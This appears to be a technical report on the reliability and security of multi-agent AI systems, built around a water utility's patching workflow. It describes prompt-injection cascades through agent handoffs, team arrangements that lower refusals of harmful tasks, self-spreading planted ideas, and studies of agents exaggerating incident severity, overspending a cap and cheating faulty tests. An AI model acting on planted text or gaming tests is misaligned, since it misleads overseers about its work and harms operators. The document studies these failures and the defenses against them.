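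Missing information explained only some of the violations. In one run, the billing agent read that the customer had already received $40 and paid another $10. The next agent read the new total of $50 and paid $15. In 69% of the 48 runs that exceeded the cap in any way, the agent whose payment crossed it could already see the earlier total. Only 12.5% of the agents that crossed the cap had searched for the policy, and only one explicitly acknowledged the cap. Violations were more common when prompts and warnings stressed performance targets (26 of 30 runs, compared with 21 of 30 under milder pressure).

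A check that evaluates each payment separately cannot enforce the cap without blocking legitimate payments. If it allows one $20 payment, it allows all five, and the total reaches $100. A limit of $8 per agent would guarantee the cap, since 5 × $8 = $40. But in this workflow a payment had to reach $10 to $15 before it improved the customer's satisfaction, so payments under the lower limit would be useless. To allow useful payments and still enforce the cap, the check has to track the running total. Kanchi cites a proof by Pandey and colleagues that, in general, authorizing each action separately does not guarantee that the whole sequence is authorized.

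A running total is not always enough, because a permitted action can also be based on a false statement. Kanchi had pairs of agents handle security incidents. Each agent had its own incident, and they shared one slot for urgent help, which went to the more severe incident. An agent could delay the other by changing the other's incident, which was outside its assignment, or by exaggerating the severity of its own, which was within its assignment. Software that refused every action on the other agent's incident reduced missed deadlines from 15 of 40 runs to none for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 14 of 40 to none for DeepSeek V3.2. Some agents still exaggerated. When a model did the checking instead of fixed rules, one exaggeration made the other agent miss its deadline. A check would need separate evidence of an incident's severity to catch such exaggeration.

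Ma and colleagues repaired the compensation workflow by checking every payment against the customer's total for the quarter. In 20 new runs, no total exceeded the $40 cap. However, an audit of those runs found a new way around the controls. After finance rejected a request, another agent paid it under its own $20 limit. To prevent this, the shared record would have to include refusals as well as payments.

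## Retries, shared state and recovery

The water utility's actuator sends a patch to a server and receives no confirmation. The server may never have received the request, it may have crashed halfway through the installation, or it may have installed the patch but lost the reply. The orchestrator cannot distinguish these cases because it receives no reply in any of them. If it tries again, it may install the patch twice and restart the server during working hours. If it assumes the patch was installed, the server may stay vulnerable. If it stops, someone has to find out what happened.

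### Idempotent actions and request identifiers

An idempotent action has the same effect whether it happens once or several times. "Set the software to version 4.2" is idempotent, but "add a rule to the firewall" may leave two copies of the rule if repeated. The system tested in *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) retries after a timeout only when repeating the action is safe.

For other actions, the sender can attach a unique identifier to the request and reuse it on every retry. The receiving system keeps a list of the identifiers it has handled. If one arrives again, the system returns the earlier result without repeating the action.

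The sender can't ensure on its own that an action happens exactly once. If it never retries, some actions won't happen, and if it retries until it gets a reply, some will happen twice. The receiver has to save each request's identifier, so that it can recognize a retry, and make the change in a single step. If it crashes after saving the identifier but before making the change, it will ignore the retry of an action that never took place. If it crashes after making the change but before saving the identifier, it will repeat the action on the retry. A database can do both in one transaction, but a server running an installer usually can't. When it can't, the orchestrator has to check which version the server is running before retrying.

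Even an idempotent action can do harm if the retry arrives late. Suppose the first request installed the patch, and an engineer then removed it because it broke a program. A delayed retry would reinstall the patch. The utility could prevent this by giving each request an expiry time, or by having the server accept a request only if the server's state has not changed since the orchestrator last checked it.

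### Duplicates and unknown outcomes

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested these mechanisms with 96 responses that language models had produced in advance for 24 invented cases. Xu ran them under ten types of fault, such as a crash just after the target system had made a change. The target kept its own record, so Xu could compare what had happened with what the agent software had recorded. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux.

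In 200 test cases with a crash or a repeated request, three set-ups without protection against duplicates each repeated an action 117 times, while the full version, which used identifiers and a saved record of every action, repeated none. In a follow-up that dropped or delayed replies, the simpler set-ups repeated 66 of 100 actions, all of them new alerts or ticket updates. They never repeated a change to a case's status, because the target accepted the change only if the case still had the expected status.

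Preventing duplicate actions did not show whether an action had taken effect before a crash. When Xu switched off reconciliation, the step in which the software checks with the target after a crash, no action happened twice, but the outcome stayed unknown in all 100 cases where the crash came after the change. With reconciliation on, the software resolved all 100 cases.

On Windows, the full version handled 3 actions per second, compared with 21 for the simplest one. This wouldn't matter to a utility that installs 40 patches a month. A bigger problem is that when Xu made the evidence log fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved, because the software can't mark an action complete without evidence. The utility should decide beforehand whether agents may continue when the log is down.

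The trials reused the same 24 cases many times, on a target that Xu had built to honour the identifiers. They show what each mechanism does, but not how often real systems duplicate actions.

### Checkpoints and sagas

A checkpoint is a saved record of how far a job has got. If the orchestrator crashes after the tester has finished, a checkpoint lets it resume at the approval stage instead of starting again. Safe recovery works like this:

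1. Before each action, the orchestrator saves the request and its identifier.
2. When the reply arrives, it saves the result.
3. After a crash, it skips the actions that have results. If an action has a request but no result, it checks with the target.
4. If the target can't give an answer, a person decides.

Recovery can itself cause duplicate actions. In the experiments in *Atomix* (2026), restoring a checkpoint and replaying the work could repeat calls to outside systems, because the checkpoint restored the workflow's state but did not undo what the workflow had already done elsewhere.

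Sometimes a system can't finish a job and has to undo the steps it has completed. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga for long database jobs, which would lock the data until they finished if run as single transactions. A saga divides the job into smaller transactions *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, each with a compensating action *C*ᵢ that reverses its effect. If the job fails after *T*ⱼ, the system runs *C*ⱼ, then *C*ⱼ₋₁, and so on back to *C*₁. The utility might take a server out of service, copy its disk and install the patch. If the server then won't restart, the system restores the disk from the copy and puts the server back in service.

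Compensation doesn't always return everything to how it was. Restoring a disk from a backup also erases any records that programs saved after the backup was made. Nothing can compensate for a leaked password, and the most anyone can do about a mistaken email is send a correction. Compensating actions can also fail, for instance if an agent has deleted the backup, so they should be idempotent to let the system retry them safely. Designers should put an irreversible action after all the other steps that might fail.

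### When the worker is a language model

Ordinary workflow software can recover by replaying its steps because the same program with the same inputs takes the same path, but a language model may take a different one. Suppose an agent repairs a program on a server by changing its configuration file, but times out before it can report this. On the retry, it reinstalls an older version of the program instead. The server now has both changes, which nobody has tested together.

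Identifiers are also harder to assign when agents choose their actions as they work. Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak (2026), in *Agent Mesh*, studied failures on their own platform, where agents write, test and repair software. The designers had listed the platform's recovery actions in advance, and a lock prevented duplicates of them. But the agents chose most of their other actions during the job, so programmers could not attach identifiers beforehand. In one case, a log outside the agents' workspace collected 21 events over six runs of the same job. A test that expected one event found three because it also counted events from earlier runs, so the component could not pass even though its code was correct.

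To prevent duplicate actions, the orchestrator's software can assign an identifier to each tool call and save the exact request before sending it. On a retry, it resends the saved request without calling the model again. Calculating the identifier from the request's text is less safe, because if the model rewords a support ticket, the identifier changes and a second ticket will probably be created. Xu's experiment reused saved responses, so it did not measure how often a model would create duplicates by choosing a new action.

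If the model does have to choose again, it needs a record of what the earlier attempt changed. Shaikh and colleagues conclude that replay restores an agent's position but not its behaviour. They found the same problem with tests that agents had written, which could pass once and fail the next time. Their platform now sets aside a test's results if they differ between runs on the same files in the same environment.

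### Stale copies and conflicting edits

Agents that share files can also interfere with each other even when nothing crashes. Suppose the orchestrator reads version 7 of the utility's list of office servers. An engineer then creates version 8 by removing from the list a server that has become part of the control network. If the orchestrator keeps using version 7, it will send a patch to that server. If two agents edit version 7 at the same time, whichever saves last erases the other's changes.

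A lock prevents conflicting edits by letting only one agent write at a time. With version checks, agents can work in parallel, but the system rejects a save if the file has changed since the agent read it. The agent then has to redo its edit, which can be slow and expensive for a language model. A staleness limit sets how out of date an agent's copy may be.

*Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) adapts the method processor cores use to keep their copies of memory consistent. A central service lets one agent write at a time, numbers each saved version, and notifies the other agents that their copies are out of date. Those agents fetch the new version only when they need it. The method was tested in a simulation where four agents shared three documents over 40 steps. When 5% of the agents' actions were edits, it used 95% fewer tokens than sending every document to every agent at every step. When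 half were edits, it used 84% fewer. A system whose agents already fetch documents on demand would save less.

Locks have to expire, or a crashed agent could block a file forever. Parakhin's locks expire after 30 seconds by default. On slow cloud machines, where responses could take more than 20 seconds, locks sometimes expired before the model finished writing, and the service discarded valid edits. A longer limit would avoid some of these losses, but a crashed agent would then block the file for longer.

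The evidence for the staleness limit is weak. Parakhin reports that a model checker, a program that explores every possible state of a design, examined about 2,400 states with three agents and found no violation of a limit of three. But the published specification lets an agent keep reading its copy indefinitely and never resets the count of reads, so five reads in a row would break the limit.

The utility should not accept any staleness in the server list. Parakhin points out that checking for a new version at every access would eliminate the token savings. However, the actuator only needs to check immediately before each installation and keep the list locked until the installation finishes.

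### Loops, budgets and circuit breakers

Retries multiply when several layers of a system make them. If the orchestrator, a supervisor and the actuator each try up to three times, the server can receive 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests. The extra attempts may help with a brief network fault, but if a password has expired, all 27 fail and may lock the account. The utility could allow only one layer to retry, or set a shared limit on attempts, time and tokens for the whole job.

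Timeouts are hard to set because small delays can grow. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026), adding a one-second delay to a single model call lengthened the whole run by about one second in a simple system with a planner and a programmer. In ChatDev, where agents exchange many messages, the same delay lengthened the run by 48 seconds on average, with a median of 14. Some of that difference may be ordinary variation between runs. Even so, a timeout based only on the expected length of each call could stop a healthy job.

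A circuit breaker is software that stops sending requests to a component after too many failures, waits, and then tries again. It can't stop a loop in which every call succeeds. On the platform that Shaikh and colleagues studied, an agent that was supposed to check other agents' work made the same tool call 54 times in 11 minutes. Each call succeeded, and the loop ended only when a person stopped the run.

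The platform now stops an agent after four identical tool calls, and it also checks for progress. Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026), in *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, propose a general test for progress but report no experiments. The software adds up the remaining subtasks, pending approvals and active retries, and treats the job as stuck if the total does not fall over a set number of steps. At the utility, this rule would need an exception for patches waiting for the engineer.

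A poor measure of progress can stop work that is going well. An earlier detector in *Agent Mesh* compared the name of the failing check from one round to the next. The name stayed the same whether the agent had fixed four defects or none, so the detector stopped every repair by a model in the third round. It stopped work on one component that had gone from crashing to failing five tests, and then only two. All six components had been complete at one point in the run, but only three were complete at the end.

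### Safeguards that block correct work

Shaikh and colleagues recorded 147 incidents across 81 runs. In 12 of them, the platform's own checks blocked correct work. In the most wasteful case, a wrong diagnosis limited an agent to certain files, and it could neither read nor edit the one that contained the fault. The agent took 107 turns without getting any changes accepted. In another case, a test program used the wrong method to log in, and the server correctly refused it. The platform treated the refusal as a defect and went through six rounds of repair in about an hour.

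Sending a failure to the wrong agent can do more damage than blocking it. In one case, a fault in two components led the platform to reopen five, and the agents responsible for the other three broke working code.

The platform now tests its 13 checks at start-up on examples known to be correct, and it won't start if any check rejects one. It also lets an agent edit a file outside its assigned set after refusing the edit twice. It did this five times in one run, including for a file whose refusal had caused a component to fail the day before. This exception is sensible for a software repair but would be dangerous for the utility's actuator, which could then reach a pump controller by repeating a request. Repeated refusals there should alert the engineer without lifting the restriction.

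The platform's own team diagnosed the incidents and was more likely to write down the interesting ones, so 12 out of 147 is not a failure rate. The team also had no comparison group, so it could not measure how much the remedies helped. A platform with fewer checks would probably block less correct work but also let through more bad work.

### Injecting faults on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately causing faults to test how a system handles them. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) built AgentChaos, a fault-injection tool that alters a model's responses before they reach the agent software. It has 65 fault settings, including server errors, timeouts, empty replies, garbled text and replies cut to 30% of their length. A fault can occur once, on every call, on 30% of calls or on the first three calls.

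They tested five agent systems with four models. The table gives the average drop in success on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, for the four systems that attempted it. Each range covers all four models.

| System | How it works | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| MapCoder | Planner, programmer and debugger work in sequence | 46–49 |
| MAD | Agents debate proposals | 18–24 |
| AutoGen | A programmer and a program runner work in a loop | 15–21 |
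| EvoMAC | A group of agents revises its work repeatedly | 18–24 |

In AgentChaos's figures, the ranking varied by model, although its project page says it was identical for all of them. MapCoder always did worst, but EvoMAC lost the least with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and more than MAD and AutoGen with the other three models. The results do suggest that a fixed sequence is fragile. Similarly, in tests by Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), designs that loop back to check and revise their work neutralised over 40% of the faults that caused linear workflows to collapse.

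Truncation did the most damage of any fault, and diagnostic methods identified it correctly only 4.3% of the time. Agent software usually detected a server error and retried, but a truncated reply could pass for a complete one. If a reply listing 40 vulnerable servers lost everything after the twelfth, the utility's orchestrator might patch 12 and report that it had finished. Including the expected number of servers in the message would let ordinary software detect the loss.

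Using a larger model may not help much with tool faults. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) compared two open models on 25 tasks with faulty tools, and the 120-billion-parameter model tolerated the faults no better than the 20-billion-parameter model.

AgentChaos changes only the model's responses, so it would not test what happens when a server installs a patch but the confirmation is lost. The utility could test this by installing a patch on a copy of a server and discarding the reply. It should then check how many times the patch was installed and whether the orchestrator's record is correct. Guidance from Amazon Web Services, *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, recommends running fault-injection experiments at least once a month, with written criteria for acceptable performance and recovery time.

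## How attacks and cheating spread between agents

Attackers plant misleading text, which agents may then pass on through the same handoffs that carry their ordinary work. Sharma and King (2025), in *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems*, call this agent cascading injection. A malicious input compromises one agent, and the damage spreads to the agents that trust its output.

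### Where an attacker can get in

Any document an agent reads can carry an attack, including web pages, emails and vulnerability notices. Any tool can too, because the model reads its description and results. Text planted in an agent's memory during one job can affect a later one, and Pan and colleagues cite research in which attackers planted entries just by sending an agent queries. Someone who controls the connection between two agents can alter their messages, and a supplier can provide an agent whose own instructions are malicious.

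Handoffs let attackers influence agents they can't contact directly. Anyone who can publish a notice can get text to the utility's reader, whose output eventually influences what the actuator does, even though outsiders can't contact the actuator themselves.

### From a notice to an installation

Suppose an attacker publishes a notice about a program the utility uses. The notice is mostly accurate, but one passage presents an extra, harmful change to the server as part of the fix.

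| Stage | How the attack continues | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Reader fetches the notice | The notice is on a site where anyone can post | Accepting notices only from the software makers |
| Reader reads it | The model treats the passage as an instruction | A model that resists planted instructions, or a filter |
| Reader reports | Its summary lists the extra change as part of the fix | A fixed form for product, version and severity, with no free text |
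| Orchestrator assigns the work | It copies the summary into the writer's instructions | Software that rejects instructions containing outside text |
| Writer prepares the patch | It adds the extra change | Comparing the patch's fingerprint with the software maker's |
| Tester tries the patch | The server's programs still run, so the patch passes | A test that lists everything the patch changed |
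| Engineer approves it | The summary describes a routine fix | An approval request that ordinary software builds from the list of changes |
| Actuator installs it | The change takes effect with administrator rights | An account that cannot make changes of that kind |

The attack becomes harder to recognise at the fourth stage, when the writer receives the passage as an order from its own orchestrator. Until then, the passage is text from an outside document.

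### One compromised agent

*ACIArena* (An, Li et al., 2026) tested how much damage one compromised agent can do. It combined tasks in mathematics, programming, science and medicine with 28 attacks to make 1,356 test cases, and ran them on six well-known multi-agent systems. The attacks used poisoned inputs, malicious agent instructions or altered messages. An automated process refined their wording so that they looked ordinary but still worked.

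Programming was the most vulnerable field. With GPT-4o mini, attacks meant to make the system do something the user hadn't requested succeeded in 100% of programming cases in two systems and in 95%, 81%, 48% and 20% in the other four. On medical questions, the rates ranged from 0% to 47% across the five systems tested. The system with the 20% rate solved only 14% of its programming tasks when nobody attacked it, so it may have been too weak to carry out the attacker's instructions.

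Topology alone did not predict the results. In one experiment, changing the agents' roles without changing the topology turned an attack that almost always worked into one that mostly failed. Systems with an agent assigned to criticise the others' work were generally safer. The models tested are from 2024 or earlier, so the attack success rates are probably too high for current ones. However, a more capable model was not always safer, and GPT-4o mini resisted the attacks better than the larger GPT-4o.

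### How topology changes what agents refuse

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compared topologies directly, but with a different kind of attack, in which a malicious user openly asked for something harmful and no agent was compromised. The table shows how often GPT-4o completed the harmful task as a single agent and as a team of specialists.

| Arrangement | Web browser (100 tasks) | Programming (160 tasks) | Desktop computer (44 tasks) |
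|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Hierarchy | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Peer network | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

Refusal rates probably differ because of how much of the request each agent sees. In the browser tasks, the orchestrator divided the request into clicks and form entries, each of which looked harmless to the specialist that received it. Agents in the peer network saw the whole goal and refused more often. In the programming chain, the later agents received the request as what looked like a normal design specification. Refusals at the planning stage fell from 84% for a single agent to 8% in the chain.

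An injected instruction that gets past an orchestrator would probably become harder to recognise in the same way. Giving the agents a shared memory did not reliably help, and sometimes made them more likely to complete the harmful task. The choice of model mattered more. GPT-5.4 completed none of the harmful programming tasks and at most 3% of the browser tasks, regardless of how the designers divided the roles.

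### Ideas that copy themselves

Some planted text also persuades the agent that reads it to pass it on. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one of six agents on a programming project an idea to promote, such as whale conservation or the supremacy of AI over people. They used a language model to rewrite that agent's instructions over many rounds and kept the versions that spread the idea best. They counted an agent as infected if it ended up advocating the idea in its own memory file.

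When the first agent could message all the others, the harmful idea about AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those on GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the first agent could reach only one other agent, which could reach the rest, far fewer agents adopted the ideas. This supports limiting which agents can message each other. However, ideas that the researchers had refined for longer chains survived up to ten transfers, though their content often changed. A brief warning about such ideas in each agent's instructions gave almost complete protection.

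### Cheating without an attacker

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other without being attacked. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments, with the design and analysis fixed beforehand. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. They were instructed not to tailor programs to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that input.

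When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier programs, each marked as accepted or rejected by an automatic check. Of the agents that saw a cheat the check had accepted, 94% went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In the first round, before there was anything to copy, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence explaining that the system accepts any program that passes the visible tests.

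Rejecting a cheat only partly stopped it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record cheated too. In another experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest teammates worked much better before the system accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, while 82% copied one marked as accepted.

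Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see six neighbours' programs without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds, and 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Copying may not explain the whole gap, because a separate experiment found that seeing six honest teammates fail also raised cheating, from 0% to 14%. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

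The total of 20,111 counts each agent once per round, and about four-fifths of those agents ran on gpt-5.6-luna. The 94% and 44% figures come from that model alone. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

The tasks resemble deployed work, where programming agents often share files and rely on automatic tests. But an honest agent could never pass these tasks, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The nearest equivalent at the utility is a patch that cannot pass one of the tester's checks because the check is wrong. If the writer gets around the check and the patch is logged as accepted, later writers may do the same. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests that the agents can't see.

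Cheating may also have spread between agents outside the laboratory. In 2026, OpenAI agents found a message board where other agents had posted exploits, and at least one used them. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Redwood Research thinks some may have found it by accident, and suggests that training models to work as subagents may teach them to copy their peers.

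### When copying grows or dies out

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models example programs written by smaller models that had learned in training to exploit loopholes in the software that runs the tests. After seeing ten examples from one of the cheating models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its own programs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in less than 1%. However, when GPT-5.5 could revise its failed programs, it cheated on about a quarter of the tasks it had first failed, which a test allowing only one attempt would have missed.

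They also worked out when cheating spreads from one group of agents to the next. Suppose a small share *x* of the programs that agents pass on are cheats, and each new agent sees *k* of these programs. The chance that it sees a cheat is about *kx*. If it copies the cheat with probability θ, about *kx*θ of all attempts produce a new cheat. If a share *u* of attempts pass honestly, cheats make up about *kx*θ/*u* of the next group's passing programs. Each step therefore multiplies the share of cheats by:

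*R* = *k*θ/*u*

Cheating grows if *R* is above 1 and dies out if *R* is below 1. With five examples and a 10% chance of copying, *R* is 0.6 on tasks that agents solve honestly 80% of the time, and 1.7 on tasks they solve honestly 30% of the time. Cheating spreads more easily on hard tasks because there are fewer honest solutions to copy.

An orchestrator can make cheating worse without cheating itself. Several orchestrators in the study gave more work to the cheating agent than to an honest version of the same model because they could see how often each agent's programs had passed. A separate reviewing agent blocked most cheats but also rejected some genuine solutions.

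### What filters achieve

The simplest defence against planted instructions is a filter that looks for suspicious text. An and colleagues tested one such detector and several alternatives on programming tasks. The first three columns show how often attackers made the system do something the user hadn't requested.

| Defence | AutoGen | AgentVerse | MetaGPT | Tasks MetaGPT solved without an attack |
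|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 50% | 79% | 58% |
| Trained detector | 96% | 53% | 91% | 26% |
| Repeating the user's task after outside text | 80% | 33% | 10% | 51% |
| An agent that checks for safety | 36% | 40% | 12% | 7% |
| Keeping only what the task needs | 8% | 12% | 0% | 44% |

The detector gave no protection, possibly because a message from a compromised agent can look just like a normal one. Repeating the user's task worked well for MetaGPT against these attacks, but it raised the success rate of attempts to extract secrets from 60% to 72%. In those attempts, the harmful request was part of the task, so repeating the task reinforced the request.

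The last defence removes everything from an agent's messages and memory that its task doesn't need. It worked best overall, but attacks meant to spoil AutoGen's work still succeeded 83% of the time. All these results come from a fixed set of attacks. *CARI* (2026) cites evaluations in which defences that had stopped a fixed set of attacks failed against attackers who adapted to them.

### Separating data from instructions

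A more reliable approach keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) does this with two models. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the outside text and extracts what the program needs, such as a version number. Ordinary software then runs the program. An instruction planted in the outside text can change the extracted value but cannot add a step.

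A false value can still do harm, so the software also records where each value came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, it checks these records against the owner's rules. For example, the utility could require the address of any patch download to come from its own list, not from a notice. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that in tests on single agents, CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks and completed a similar share of tasks.

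*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before the program runs. It converts the program into a map of every path it could take and looks for one that breaks a rule. For example, a rule might forbid agents from disconnecting a computer from the network without approval from the incident team. If a path leaves out the approval, the privileged model receives that path and corrects its plan. The check sometimes rejects safe programs because it simplifies loops.

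### Why the separation fails at a handoff

Giving every agent its own copy of CaMeL does not protect the whole system. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) demonstrated this with three agents. A database agent retrieved details of job applicants, an orchestrator had them summarised, and a third agent sent the summary to a colleague. A planted instruction in the database passed safely through the first two agents as data. But the orchestrator put the summary into its request to the third agent, whose privileged model read the request as a trusted instruction. The third agent then also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

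They prove that this weakness arises whenever an agent can include a tool's result in a request to another agent, because the second agent's plan can then depend on untrusted text. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each handoff into an instruction and a separate set of data. The software blocks an instruction if any part of it came from a tool, and the receiving agent's privileged model never receives the data.

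They tested each design on 949 cases per model, with the planted instructions in tool results:

| Model | Attacks that succeed, no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The protection made the agents less useful. On a separate set of 112 tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the success rate fell by about 14 points in total. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL much slower than filters.

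For those two models, the defence prevented few attacks in this test and greatly reduced the amount of work they completed. The case for using it depends on attackers who keep trying new wording, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large trial in which such attackers succeeded against every leading model. A utility that could lose control of its servers has good reason to accept less completed work in exchange for the protection.

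Multi-CaMeL doesn't guarantee that the data is true, so a false notice could still give the wrong version number or make the program take the wrong planned path. The researchers ran their tests without any rules on how agents may use data, so the results don't show how well such rules work.

### Identity and segmentation

If the utility's agents share one account, a server cannot distinguish the actuator's requests from those of a compromised reader. With separate accounts, each server can reject requests from every agent except the actuator, and an engineer can shut down one agent without stopping the rest.

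Signing messages lets agents detect whether someone altered them on the way. The sender uses a secret key to compute a signature from the message, and the receiver checks it with a matching public key. A signature doesn't help if the sender is compromised, or if an honest agent repeats a planted instruction it has read. It doesn't stop cheating from spreading either, since the agent that cheats is a genuine member of the team.

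Segmentation divides a system into parts with few connections between them, so that a compromised part cannot reach the others. The utility could let the reader use the web but not the servers, and let the actuator use the listed servers but not the web. Neither would connect to the pump controllers. Shared memory needs similar limits because it can carry planted text between the parts. Pan and colleagues recommend recording the origin of each item in memory, which would let the utility find and delete everything that came from a bad notice.

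These divisions can conflict with other safeguards. A tester that fetches the software maker's notice itself is also exposed to any text planted in it. An ordinary program could fetch the notice instead and give the tester only the version number and the patch's fingerprint.

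## Automated monitors and human approval

Mistakes, lost instructions and attacks can all lead to the same harmful tool call, so a check just before the call can stop it whatever the cause. The water utility could use a mechanical rule, a test, a second model or the engineer's approval as this check, but passing means something different for each one.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open | Example at the utility |
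|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical rule or formal proof | The stated property holds in every case it covers | Whether it is the right property | The file's fingerprint matches the approved patch |
| Test | The software worked in the cases someone tried | All the other cases | The patch runs on a copy of the server |
| Second model's judgement | A model found nothing wrong | Whether the model was right | A monitor reviews the tool call |
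| Person's approval | Someone with authority accepted the action | How closely that person looked | The engineer agrees to the installation |

The table orders the checks by how certain their results are, from most to least. This order does not rank their usefulness, because the most certain checks also cover the least.

### What a proof checker makes possible

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a flow that starts smoothly could reach infinite speed. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that it can, under a smooth outside force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the group of agents responsible had about 10,000 working at once and sent 2.7 million messages. The group had the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean,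 a programming language for proofs, and verify it.

A small part of Lean, called the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Nobody had to read 2.7 million messages or know how often each agent made mistakes, because the kernel would have rejected a proof with a gap. Failed attempts wasted only computation. With such a check, even unreliable agents can produce a dependable result, as long as one of them eventually succeeds.

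A bug in Lean's kernel could let a false proof through, and Lean has had bugs. However, Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. This matters most for proofs that nobody can read, such as the 17 million lines of Lean that prove the Riemann hypothesis.

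The kernel also doesn't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of a failed attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. The Lean version allows *a*, *b* and *c* to be 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Of 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem at all, though OpenAI had never said it did.

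Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asks about any such proof: whether the formal statement is the intended one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. Software can help with most of these checks, but a person has to judge whether the formal statement is the intended one.

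### Why few security actions have one

The labour required used to be a major obstacle to formal proof. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour. AI can now write some formal proofs in hours or days, including proofs about security software. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a system that proves the correctness of cryptographic code already in production.

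A proof can also cover far more cases than a test. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes an AI that rewrote a compression library in Lean. The new version passed its tests, which covered only the inputs someone had chosen. The AI then proved the code correct for every possible input.

Such a proof needs an exact statement of what the software must do. For a compression program, this includes the requirement that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. Nobody can state as exactly that a patch will not harm the utility, because the patch's effects depend on which programs the staff use, how each server is set up that day and whether the software maker's notice is true. The utility also cannot let thousands of agents try installations until one works.

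Ordinary software can check the parts of the decision that have exact answers, such as whether the fingerprint matches, whether the server is on the list and whether the engineer's approval is on record. But like the faulty version of Fermat's theorem, these rules may not express what their writers meant. If the list still includes a server that now belongs to the control network, the check will pass even though the server should have been removed.

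### Alarms and base rates

For questions that no rule can settle, the utility can add a monitor, a second model that reviews each tool call. Suppose the agents take 2,000 actions a day, of which 2 are harmful. The monitor catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. On an average day, it raises:

- 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 real alarms
- 1,998 × 0.01 ≈ 20 false alarms

The monitor judges 99% of the actions correctly, but only about 9% of its roughly 22 alarms are real because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones 999 to 1.

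If a share *r* of actions is harmful, and the monitor catches a share *s* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, the share of alarms that are real is:

*rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

When harmful actions are rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of alarms that are real much more than catching more harmful actions does. Even if the monitor caught every harmful action, only 9% of its alarms would be real. To make half of them real, the utility would need to reduce the false-alarm rate to about 0.1%. If the rate rose to 5%, there would be about 102 alarms a day, and fewer than 2% would be real. At five minutes each, checking 102 alarms would take the engineer more than eight hours, compared with less than two hours for 22 alarms.

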